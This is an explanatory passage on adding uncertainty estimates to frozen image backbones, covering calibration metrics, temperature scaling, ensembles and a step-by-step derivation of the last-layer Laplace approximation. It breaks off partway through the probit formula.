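# Adding uncertainty estimates to a trained image model by freezing it and fitting a small head: the Laplace approximation and MLP heads

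## Background: backbones, heads and how an uncertainty estimate is scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. An uncertainty estimate is an additional number that indicates how likely the classifier's answer for a given picture is to be wrong. With a good estimate, a clinic could let the network label the easy scans and send the doubtful ones to a doctor. Most classifiers come without a good estimate, and retraining a large network to get one takes a lot of compute. A post-hoc method instead leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a small module on the vectors the network produces. The two main kinds of module are a Gaussian distribution over the weights of the last layer (the Laplace approximation) and a small neural network that predicts the classifier's loss on an image.

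### The two parts of a classifier

The backbone, the large part of the network, turns an image into a vector of numbers called features. This vector is also called an embedding or a representation. The head, a much smaller part, turns the features into class probabilities.

The Vision Transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, gives a sense of the sizes. It cuts the image into square patches and passes them through a stack of attention layers. The Base version has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and it outputs 768 features. ImageNet-1k, the usual benchmark, has 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images. A linear head for it therefore needs a weight matrix $W$ of 1,000 × 768 entries and a bias vector $b$ of 1,000, or 769,000 numbers in all, less than one per cent of the size of the backbone. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the features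 of image $x$, the head computes

$$z = W\phi(x) + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, one per class. The second formula, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers $p_k$ that sum to one. The class with the largest $p_k$ is the prediction, and that value is usually taken as the model's confidence.

The backbone and head are often trained together, but a backbone can also be frozen, which means it keeps its trained values while other parts are trained. For example, *DINOv3-B/16* is a transformer of the same size that learned its features without class labels. With its backbone frozen and only a linear head fitted, it picks the right ImageNet class 83.56% of the time, according to *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026). Its feature vector also has 768 entries, while *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) lists 512 for the image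 encoder CLIP B/16.

Freezing also reduces the compute needed for experiments on the head. In *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) ran the training images through the trained network once, stored the features with their labels, and did all the uncertainty work on that dataset. For ImageNet and a ViT-Base, the stored features are about a billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

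### Why the largest softmax probability is an imperfect measure of confidence

The softmax divides a total probability of one among the known classes, so it cannot output "none of these". Its confidence also rises quickly with the gap between the logits. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. If an unusual image produces a feature vector that points in a familiar direction but is several times longer than usual, the gaps between the logits grow and the confidence approaches one, even though the image resembles the training data less. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for whole networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero: such networks are almost always highly confident far from the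 training data.

Training can also make a network's probabilities less reliable. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities on the test images got worse.

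Image classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its average confidence was 91%. Brosse and colleagues show an image of a seal that their network classified as a worm with a confidence of 0.90.

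Confidence can still help separate correct predictions from wrong ones when its values are misleading. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong predictions had a mean confidence of 80%, which is far too high. But in a randomly drawn pair of one correct and one wrong prediction, the correct one had the higher confidence 93% of the time.

Some newer image models are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their probabilities imply. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in the ImageNet models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ordinary test images. There is less evidence on whether frozen backbones with a separately fitted head are overconfident or underconfident. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) describes most such heads as poorly calibrated and says their calibration is underexplored.

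### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image or the label. For example, if a photograph of a dog is so blurred that it could be a husky or a malamute, a sensible classifier should split its probability between the two breeds. Training on another million dog photographs would not change that, because the detail that separates the breeds is missing from this picture.

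Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. An example is the uncertainty about a sharp, well-lit photograph of an astrolabe when the classifier's training images include no astrolabes. A few hundred labelled astrolabe images would probably resolve it. The photograph is also an out-of-distribution (OOD) image, which means it comes from a different source or set of classes than the training data.

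*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of model and on the features. For example, if two dog breeds differ only in the shape of their ears, and a frozen backbone's features leave that out, more labelled images of dogs will not help the head tell the breeds apart, although a different backbone might.

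Researchers cannot observe epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty directly, so they test estimates of each by proxy. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tests an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by checking whether it is higher on OOD images than on ordinary ones. For aleatoric uncertainty, it uses images that several people have labelled, and measures how well the estimate ranks the images by how much those people disagreed.

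### Scores for probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

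$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. The number depends on that choice, sometimes heavily.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gave to the true class $y$. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss is 4.6 when the true class has probability 0.01, compared with 0.7 when it has probability 0.5. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) divides this score by the number of classes. Other papers do not, so Brier scores reported on ImageNet can differ by a factor of 1,000 because of this division alone.

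NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules: only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. ECE lacks this property, so a model can have an ECE of zero by giving every prediction a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, even though that confidence doesn't show which images it is more likely to misclassify.

### Scores for rankings

Many uses of an uncertainty estimate only require ranking images from most to least uncertain. For example, a ranking is good enough for choosing which tenth of the images a person should check if it puts the images the model gets wrong near the top.

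AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. For predicting errors, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. For OOD detection, OOD images replace the wrong predictions and ordinary test images replace the correct ones.

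AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when the cases it should detect are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a digit classifier that made errors on only 1.7% of images. Using the classifier's confidence to detect those errors gave an AUROC of 97%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account how many of the flagged images really are errors, was 48%.

Work on OOD detection often also reports the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, which is measured at a single threshold. At that threshold, the detector flags 95% of the OOD images, and the score is the share of ordinary images it also flags. If a detector that flags 950 of 1,000 OOD images also flags 300 of 1,000 ordinary ones, its score is 30%. Lower is better. Some papers instead treat the ordinary images as the positive class, so the score is the share of OOD images the detector fails to flag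 when it accepts 95% of ordinary images.

The last score is for a classifier that may decline to answer. Its coverage is the share of images it answers, and its selective risk is its error rate on those images. Lowering the coverage by dropping the most uncertain images first gives a risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over all thresholds. A lower AURC is better, but a model that makes mistakes cannot reach zero, because all its errors count at full coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, therefore compare a classifier with a perfect ordering of its own predictions. In that ordering, a model with accuracy $a$ makes no errors up to coverage $a$, and beyond that it has an accuracy of $a/c$ at coverage $c$. The area between the two curves is the excess AURC. Without a correction like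 this, a more accurate model can get a better AURC even if its uncertainty estimate is worse.

### A worked example with six predictions

Suppose a classifier labels six photographs as cat or dog, with confidences 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94. The first four answers are right and the last two are wrong. A second classifier gives the same six answers but reports a confidence of two thirds every time. The ECE here uses five bins of width 0.2, so each classifier's predictions fall in a single bin.

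| Score | Confidences 0.99 to 0.94 | Constant confidence 0.667 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.298 | 0 |
| NLL | 0.985 | 0.637 |
| Brier score | 0.298 | 0.222 |
| AUROC for errors | 1 | 0.5 |
| AURC | 0.089 | 0.333 |

The first classifier ranks its errors perfectly, since both wrong answers have lower confidence than every right one. Its AURC of 0.089 is the best that any ranking of these answers could achieve. But it is badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 96.5% and an accuracy of 67%. Its ECE and Brier score agree only by coincidence. The constant classifier is perfectly calibrated on these six images, but its confidence doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. It still has a better NLL and Brier score, because both metrics heavily penalize the first classifier's two confident mistakes.

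The same split appears at ImageNet scale, where Mucsányi and colleagues found that temperature scaling and the last-layer Laplace approximation had much lower ECE than the plain softmax but no better AUROC for detecting errors.

### Temperature scaling, the cheap comparison

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 softens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. Fitting $T$ by minimising NLL on held-out labelled images takes a fraction of a second once the logits are available.

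It cannot change the predicted class. If $z_i > z_j$ and $T > 0$, then $z_i/T > z_j/T$, and because the exponential is an increasing function,

$$\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}} > \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so the accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits that leaves the predictions unchanged.

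Applied to the first cat-and-dog classifier, the best temperature for those six answers is about 3.64. The confidences drop to between 0.78 and 0.68, NLL falls from 0.985 to 0.590, and ECE falls from 0.298 to 0.054. AUROC stays at 1. (With ten bins instead of five, ECE would *rise* to 0.40, because the bins would then separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Six predictions are far too few for a stable ECE.)

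With two classes, rescaling never changes the order of the images by confidence, but with more classes it can. An image with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a slightly higher confidence than one with 0.49, 0.255 and 0.255, but at $T = 0.5$ their confidences become 0.51 and 0.65, which reverses their order. Such swaps are usually too few to matter, and Rabanser and Papernot found that rescaling of this kind does little to close the gap to a perfect ordering.

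On familiar images, though, few methods that take as little computation calibrate better than temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%, and Hekler and colleagues cut ConvNeXt's from 0.094 to 0.016. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives another reason to use it, which is that it removes differences in overall confidence between models that can hide other trends in their calibration.

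Temperature scaling has two weaknesses. First, if the model makes no mistakes on the held-out images, which can happen when there are few, the best temperature approaches zero and the model becomes completely certain. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, but that would also prevent correcting an underconfident model. Second, a temperature fitted on ordinary images may not suit unusual ones. Hekler and colleagues found that on heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling gave the EVA model a higher ECE than no correction did, by 0.034 at the worst level of corruption.

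### Deep ensembles, the expensive comparison

A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different image order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five. The ensemble predicts by averaging the networks' probabilities. This average stays sharp when the networks agree and flattens when they predict different classes. Their disagreement can also serve as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

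Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but note that their advantage shrinks when the individual networks are well calibrated. Compute and storage grow in proportion to the number of networks. Five ViT-Base models require five full training runs, storage for 430 million parameters, and five forward passes for each new image.

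## The case for leaving the trained network unchanged

The usual case for freezing a trained network rests on four claims. The first is that retraining it to get uncertainty estimates is too expensive or impossible for most users. The second is that predictions people already rely on should not change. The third is that a head trains quickly because the features need computing only once. The fourth, which researchers dispute most, is that the frozen features and the head's weights carry enough information about uncertainty.

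### Where the idea came from

The approach is older than today's large backbones. Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015), in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, used it to choose which expensive experiment to run next. That choice needs a model that predicts the result of each candidate experiment and how uncertain the prediction is. The standard model for this, a Gaussian process, takes time that grows with the cube of the number of past experiments. Snoek and colleagues instead trained a small neural network, threw away its output layer, and fitted a Bayesian linear regression on the outputs $\phi$ of the last hidden layer. The variance of a prediction is then

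$$\sigma^2 = \phi^\top K^{-1}\phi + \frac{1}{\beta}, \qquad K = \beta\,\Phi^\top\Phi + \alpha I.$$

Here $\Phi$ has one row of features per past experiment, $1/\beta$ is the variance of the noise, and $\alpha$ is the prior precision (the inverse variance of the Gaussian prior on the weights). The first term is large when $\phi$ points in a direction that few past experiments covered. $K$ has one row and one column per feature, so the time needed to invert it doesn't depend on the number of experiments.

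Snoek and colleagues also tried learning the features and the Bayesian layer together. The results were similar, so they kept the two-step version, which needed less computation. To predict whether a candidate setting would work at all, they used a Laplace approximation on the last layer.

In 2020, Brosse and colleagues extended this approach to work with any uncertainty method for classifiers. At the time, the person fitting the head had often trained the network too. Now that large pretrained backbones are widely available, many users start from a network that someone else trained on data the users will never see. Freezing is now routine in some research. For example, every image experiment in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) trains a small head on a frozen backbone, because the method refits the model for each candidate answer and refitting a whole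 network that often would take far too much computation.

### Retraining is too expensive for most users

Pretraining a large backbone takes more compute than most users have. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that one run of its largest model took 61,440 H100 GPU-hours, or seven years on a single GPU. Training a deep ensemble of five such models would take about 307,000 GPU-hours. The whole DINOv3 project, including experiments, used roughly 9 million GPU-hours.

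Putting a probability distribution over all the weights of a trained network avoids retraining but runs into memory limits. *Bayesian Inference at Scale*, from the documentation for the Fortuna software library, notes that Bayesian methods often need several copies of a model's parameters. A full covariance matrix needs far more memory. For the 86 million weights of a ViT-Base, it would have $7.4 \times 10^{15}$ entries and take up about 30 petabytes at 32-bit precision.

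But many users only need to fine-tune a backbone, which means continuing its training on their own images, and this is much cheaper than pretraining. In *DINOv2* (2023), pretraining the largest model took 22,000 GPU-hours and fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1k took 1,000. Smaller jobs can be cheaper still. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2 models to recognise British wildlife in camera-trap photographs. A run on the full dataset took about 44 minutes and 3.8 GB of GPU memory. Five such runs would take under four hours, so an ensemble is affordable here. (Its members would all start from the same pretrained weights, though, so they would probably disagree less than networks trained from scratch.)

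Fine-tuning can also be limited by a lack of data. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidential Transformation Network* that the original training data may be unavailable and that users usually have a much smaller dataset. Fine-tuning on this smaller dataset can cause overfitting and make the model less accurate. I think cost is therefore a strong argument against repeating pretraining, but a weak one against fine-tuning a mid-sized model when there are plenty of labelled images.

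### Predictions that people rely on should not change

If adding an uncertainty estimate changed some of a classifier's diagnoses, a hospital that had spent a year checking the classifier on its own scans would have to check those diagnoses again. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024) lists five design principles, the first of which is that the uncertainty estimate should not interfere with the model's main task. Methods differ in how fully they guarantee this.

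Adding a separate MLP head leaves every prediction identical, provided that training the MLP doesn't alter the backbone. The MLP reads the features and returns one number, and the classifier's logits never pass through it. In earlier versions of the method, the classifier and the MLP both trained the backbone, and their gradients conflicted. Kirchhof and colleagues stopped the MLP's gradient from reaching the backbone. On three test datasets, the share of images whose nearest neighbour in feature space had the same class was then 0.065 higher than with joint training.

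Other methods keep the predicted class but change its probability. Temperature scaling does this for any number of classes. With two classes, so does the Laplace approximation, if one uses a common formula for the average prediction. Let the head compute a single logit $\mu^\top\phi$, and let its weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The formula replaces the logit with

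$$z = \frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}}.$$

The denominator is positive, so $z$ has the same sign as the original logit and the probability stays on the same side of one half. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves this for Gaussian distributions over the weights of the last layer and of the whole network. The paper contrasts this with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several forward passes with random units switched off and can move the boundary between the classes.

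With three or more classes, averaging over sampled weights can change the predicted class as well as its probability. If the head's logits for husky, malamute and wolf are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, it predicts husky with probability 0.37. But if the wolf weights are very uncertain, two equally likely samples might give wolf logits of 4.8 and −1.2, which still average 1.8, while the other two logits stay the same. Averaging the probabilities from these samples gives 0.46 for wolf and 0.28 for husky, so the prediction changes to wolf.

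| | Husky | Malamute | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Sample with wolf logit 4.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Sample with wolf logit −1.2 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Average of the samples | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The averaged prediction is wolf, although the average logits are the same as before.

Last-layer methods usually have little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Brosse and colleagues' original network was right 70.5% of the time, and their last-layer methods scored between 70.4% and 70.7%. Individual predictions can still change without affecting accuracy, because newly correct predictions can offset newly wrong ones.

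The literature is not always clear about whether the Laplace approximation changes a network's predictions. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues wrote in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025) that Laplace approximations can be added to a trained network without affecting its prediction. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026), they listed the Laplace approximation among the methods that do not preserve the network's predictions. Both statements can be right, because the 2025 experiments were all on regression, where the usual linear approximation leaves the average prediction equal to the original one. In classification, the softmax is nonlinear, so averaging changes the probabilities.

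A user who needs the same predictions as the original network can still use a Laplace approximation by taking the class and probabilities from the original head and using the variance only as a separate uncertainty score. The calibration of those probabilities then does not improve.

Keeping predictions fixed is also not obviously desirable. If a model is overconfident, its probabilities should change, and its predicted classes sometimes improve too. In the 2026 comparison by Bergna and colleagues, a variational form of the Laplace approximation raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, from 85.9% to 86.7%. For a model not yet deployed, this gain has no obvious downside.

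### Features need computing only once

A frozen backbone always returns the same features for the same image, so the features can be computed in one pass over the training set and stored. Storing 768 features for each of the 1,281,167 training images in ImageNet-1k takes about 4 GB at 32-bit precision and half that at 16-bit.

Image models usually train with random augmentation, which makes a new cropped, flipped or recoloured copy of every image in each epoch (one pass over the training set). Each copy has its own features, so the storage needed for them grows in proportion to the number of copies.

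| Copies of each image | 16-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 GB | 3.94 GB |
| 10 | 19.7 GB | 39.4 GB |
| 100 | 197 GB | 394 GB |

Cached features from a single unaugmented copy of each image fit in a laptop's memory, but the head then sees the same inputs in every epoch, which makes overfitting easier. Kirchhof and colleagues cached features from the augmented copies for all of training, which made it up to 180 times faster. Their schedule covered 92 million copies from the larger ImageNet-21k. With 768 features per copy, the cache takes up 141 GB in 16-bit precision.

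Caching works less well for heads that need more than one vector per image. A Vision Transformer also outputs a vector for every patch, and tasks such as outlining objects use all of them. *CanViT* (2026) stored features for 1,024 patches from each of 13.2 million unaugmented images, which took up about 19 TiB. Computing them once took 8 GPU-hours, while recomputing them in each of about ten epochs would have taken 80. Saving 72 GPU-hours may not justify that much disk space, especially as the rest of the training took 166.

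An alternative to storing the encoder's outputs is to train many heads at once. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026), all the heads compared on ImageNet-1k shared each pass through the frozen encoder, and the comparison took 7 to 9 hours on one or two GPUs. Running the encoder during training allows new augmentations in every epoch, but trying another head later means running it again.

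Caching only makes fitting cheaper. A new image still has to go through the whole backbone before the head can do anything with it.

### What a head still needs

Fitting a classifier head, or an MLP that predicts the classifier's loss, requires labelled images. The natural choice is the classifier's training data, but companies often release only the weights.

A stand-in dataset can be used when the original training data are unavailable or too large to process. Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation to CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with captions. They kept both encoders fixed and put a Gaussian over the final linear layer of each. Since processing billions of training pairs was infeasible, they estimated the curvature of the loss on a subset and multiplied it by a constant to make up for the smaller sample.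 They report that the estimates stay robust even when the pretraining data are proprietary. However, the choice of stand-in affects which images count as familiar. If it has no X-rays, the estimated uncertainty may be high for X-rays even though the backbone was trained on thousands of them.

The original training settings may also be missing. The prior on the weights should match the weight decay used in training, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that people often tune the prior's variance afterwards, which also works when the original weight decay is unknown.

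Bergna and colleagues' 2026 post-hoc method requires training images but no labels. It replaces the network's activation functions with Gaussian processes whose average output equals the original function's output. The variance of these processes grows as an image's activations move away from those of the training images.

Both kinds of head need access to the features. Temperature scaling still works if a model's interface returns only class probabilities, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant that the softmax cancels. It does not work if the interface returns only a label.

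Three cruder options remain. One can check the labels against a few hundred images of known class and find, say, that "malamute" is right 70% of the time, but every image with that label gets the same confidence. One can send several cropped or flipped copies of an image and count how often the label changes, which takes several queries per image. Or one can run a public backbone on the same images and train a head on its features to predict the interface's mistakes. I expect this to work best when the two models tend to get the same images wrong.

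### Whether frozen features carry enough information

Treating only the last layer as uncertain amounts to a strong assumption about all the others. Fortuna writes the resulting posterior as

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \delta_{\theta^*_{\text{frozen}}}(\theta)\;\tilde p(\theta_{\text{trainable}} \mid \mathcal{D}).$$

The first factor puts all the probability on a single setting of the frozen weights, as if the training data determined them exactly. Gillis and Trappenberg object that this ignores epistemic uncertainty in the features. Another backbone that fits the training images equally well might give quite different features for an unfamiliar image, and a distribution over the last layer's weights doesn't account for that possibility.

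The main theoretical argument for leaving the network unchanged is that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to prevent one serious kind of overconfidence. An ordinary head becomes more confident as the feature vector gets longer. In the two-class formula above, the numerator grows with the length of $\phi$, but eventually the denominator does too, so the confidence levels off. Suppose the logit is 4 and its variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ is also 4. The ordinary head has a confidence of 0.98, and the formula gives 0.92. If the vector becomes ten times longer, the ordinary confidence is practically 1, while the formula gives 0.96 and stays there as the vector grows further. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that for two-class ReLU networks, a Gaussian over the last layer alone keeps confidence below a limit less than one, however far one scales up the input.

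This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the limit can be very close to one and the theorem concerns inputs scaled up without bound. A photograph of an unfamiliar object has ordinary pixel values, and its feature vector may have a typical length and a familiar direction. On the harder datasets they tried, Brosse and colleagues found little benefit from making more layers uncertain, which gives some practical support for leaving the trained network unchanged.

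An MLP head depends on the same frozen features as a last-layer Laplace approximation, although it doesn't assume a posterior over weights. If the backbone maps a clear photograph of an unknown animal to the same vector as a photograph of a husky, both methods give the two photographs the same uncertainty.

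## The Laplace approximation for the last layer, step by step

The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, centred on their trained values, and gets its covariance from the curvature of the training loss around them. If the loss rises steeply as a weight moves away from its trained value, only a narrow range of values fits the data, so the weight gets a small variance, while a weight that barely changes the loss gets a large one. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) dates the approximation to the eighteenth century and credits David MacKay with bringing it to neural networks.

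### From the training loss to a Gaussian

Let $\theta$ be a list of all the head's weights, and let the training data $\mathcal D$ consist of $N$ images with features $\phi_n$ and labels $y_n$. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{1}{Z}\;p(\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(y_n\mid\phi_n,\theta).$$

The constant $Z$ makes the density integrate to one. Computing it exactly would require integrating over all possible values of the weights, which is infeasible for a head with thousands of weights.

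Now let the prior $p(\theta)$ be a Gaussian with mean zero and precision $\alpha$. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid\phi_n,\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The sum is the usual cross-entropy loss and the last term is weight decay. Training with weight decay therefore looks for the minimum of $\mathcal L$, which is the MAP estimate $\hat\theta$. (Most training code averages the loss over the images instead of summing it. A weight-decay coefficient $c$ then corresponds to a prior precision of $cN$, so on ImageNet-1k a coefficient of 0.0001 means a precision of about 128.)

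Close to a minimum, a smooth function looks like a parabola. The Laplace approximation replaces $\mathcal L$ with its second-order Taylor expansion around $\hat\theta$:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)\approx\mathcal L(\hat\theta)+g^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top A\,(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $A$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, both taken at $\hat\theta$. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so the term with $g$ vanishes. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal L}$, which leaves

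$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Bigl(-\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top A\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\Bigr)\quad\text{(approximately)}.$$

This is a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma=A^{-1}$. With a single weight, inverting $A$ is one division, so a curvature of 4 gives a variance of 1/4 = 0.25. The integral for $Z$, which was infeasible for the true posterior, has a known answer for a Gaussian.

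### The curvature of a softmax head

For a softmax head, one can work out $A$ by hand. The loss on one image with true class $y$ is $-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the true class. Differentiating again removes the label, because it only contributed a constant. What remains is the derivative of the softmax itself:

$$S=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top .$$

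If the head gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this matrix is

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.21&-0.14&-0.07\\-0.14&0.16&-0.02\\-0.07&-0.02&0.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

To get from logits to weights, note that the weight connecting feature $j$ to class $k$ changes $z_k$ at the rate $\phi_j$ and leaves the other logits alone. The second derivative with respect to that weight and the one connecting feature $m$ to class $l$ is therefore $S_{kl}\,\phi_j\phi_m$. Summing over the training images and adding the prior gives

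$$A=\sum_{n=1}^{N}S_n\otimes\phi_n\phi_n^\top+\alpha I .$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each entry of $S_n$ with that entry times the whole matrix $\phi_n\phi_n^\top$. (The formula covers the biases too if one appends a constant 1 to every feature vector.)

An image adds little curvature if the head already gives one class a probability near 1. The top-left entry of $S$ is 0.21 when the first class has probability 0.7, but only 0.0099 when it has probability 0.99. About 21 images of the second kind constrain that class's weights as much as one of the first kind.

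The labels also affect $A$ only through the trained weights, so a training image that the head gets confidently wrong adds as little curvature as one it gets confidently right. The covariance measures how much evidence the training set provides about the weights in each direction of feature space, but does not separately measure where the head made mistakes.

Each row of $S$ sums to zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. The training data therefore do not constrain a shift that adds the same vector to every class's weights. Only the prior limits that shift, and without a prior, $A$ would have no inverse.

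With two classes, a single logit is enough and $S$ becomes the number $p(1-p)$. The matrix $A$ then has one row per feature and is easy to invert. Kristiadi and colleagues note that even the large ResNet-152 has only 2,048 features. But with 1,000 classes and the 768 features of a ViT-Base, $A$ would have $5.9\times10^{11}$ entries and take 2.4 terabytes at 32-bit precision, so people use approximations that need less memory and computation, such as KFAC.

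### Why the GGN equals the Hessian for a linear head

Papers on the Laplace approximation often replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). Faller and Martin (2025), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, show how the two are related. For a network of any depth, let $J_n$ hold the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights for image $n$. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss splits into two sums:

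$$\sum_n J_n^\top S_n J_n\;+\;\sum_n\sum_k\bigl(p_{nk}-y_{nk}\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta^2 z_{nk},$$

where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The GGN keeps the first sum and drops the second.

The first sum is never negative in any direction, because for any vector $u$ with one number per class, $u^\top S u$ is the variance of $u_k$ for a class $k$ drawn from the probabilities $p$, which cannot be negative. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) describes this as a key property of the GGN that the Hessian lacks. It matters for deep networks because, as Faller and Martin point out, training usually ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions. Inverting the full Hessian there would give some weights a negative variance.

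For a linear head, the GGN is the exact Hessian, however wrong the head's predictions are. The logits are linear in the weights, so the second derivatives $\nabla_\theta^2 z_{nk}$ are all zero and the second sum disappears. For deep networks, the second sum disappears only if the errors $p_{nk}-y_{nk}$ are zero or happen to cancel.

This equality depends on treating the logits as the network's output and the softmax as part of the loss. Faller and Martin note that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the softmax were part of the network, the network's output would no longer be linear in the weights, and the GGN would differ from the Hessian even for a linear head.

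### The probability for a new image

With two classes, the logit for a new image with features $\phi$ is $a=\theta^\top\phi$. Because $a$ is a linear combination of jointly Gaussian weights, it is also Gaussian, with mean $m=\hat\theta^\top\phi$ and variance $v=\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$. This step is exact for a linear head, as Daxberger and colleagues note, whereas a whole network usually needs a linear approximation to make the logit Gaussian.

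The predicted probability is the average of the logistic function $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ over this Gaussian. This average has no closed form. However, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, $F$, has almost the same S-shape, and its average over a Gaussian has a closed form. The probit formula uses this in three steps.

To match the two curves at zero, compare their slopes. The slope of $\sigma$ is $1/4$ and that of $F$ is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so stretching $F$ by $\sqrt{2\pi}/4=\sqrt{\pi/8}$ makes them equal:

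$$\sigma(a)\approx F\!\left(\sqrt{\pi/8}\;a\right).$$

The average of the right-hand side is the probability that an independent standard normal variable is smaller than $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a$. The difference between the two is Gaussian with mean $-\sqrt{\pi/8}\,m$ and variance $1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}v$, so this probability is exactly

$$F\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\pi/8}\;m}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}v}}\right).$$

Turning $F$ back into $\sigma$ with the same approximation gives the formula:

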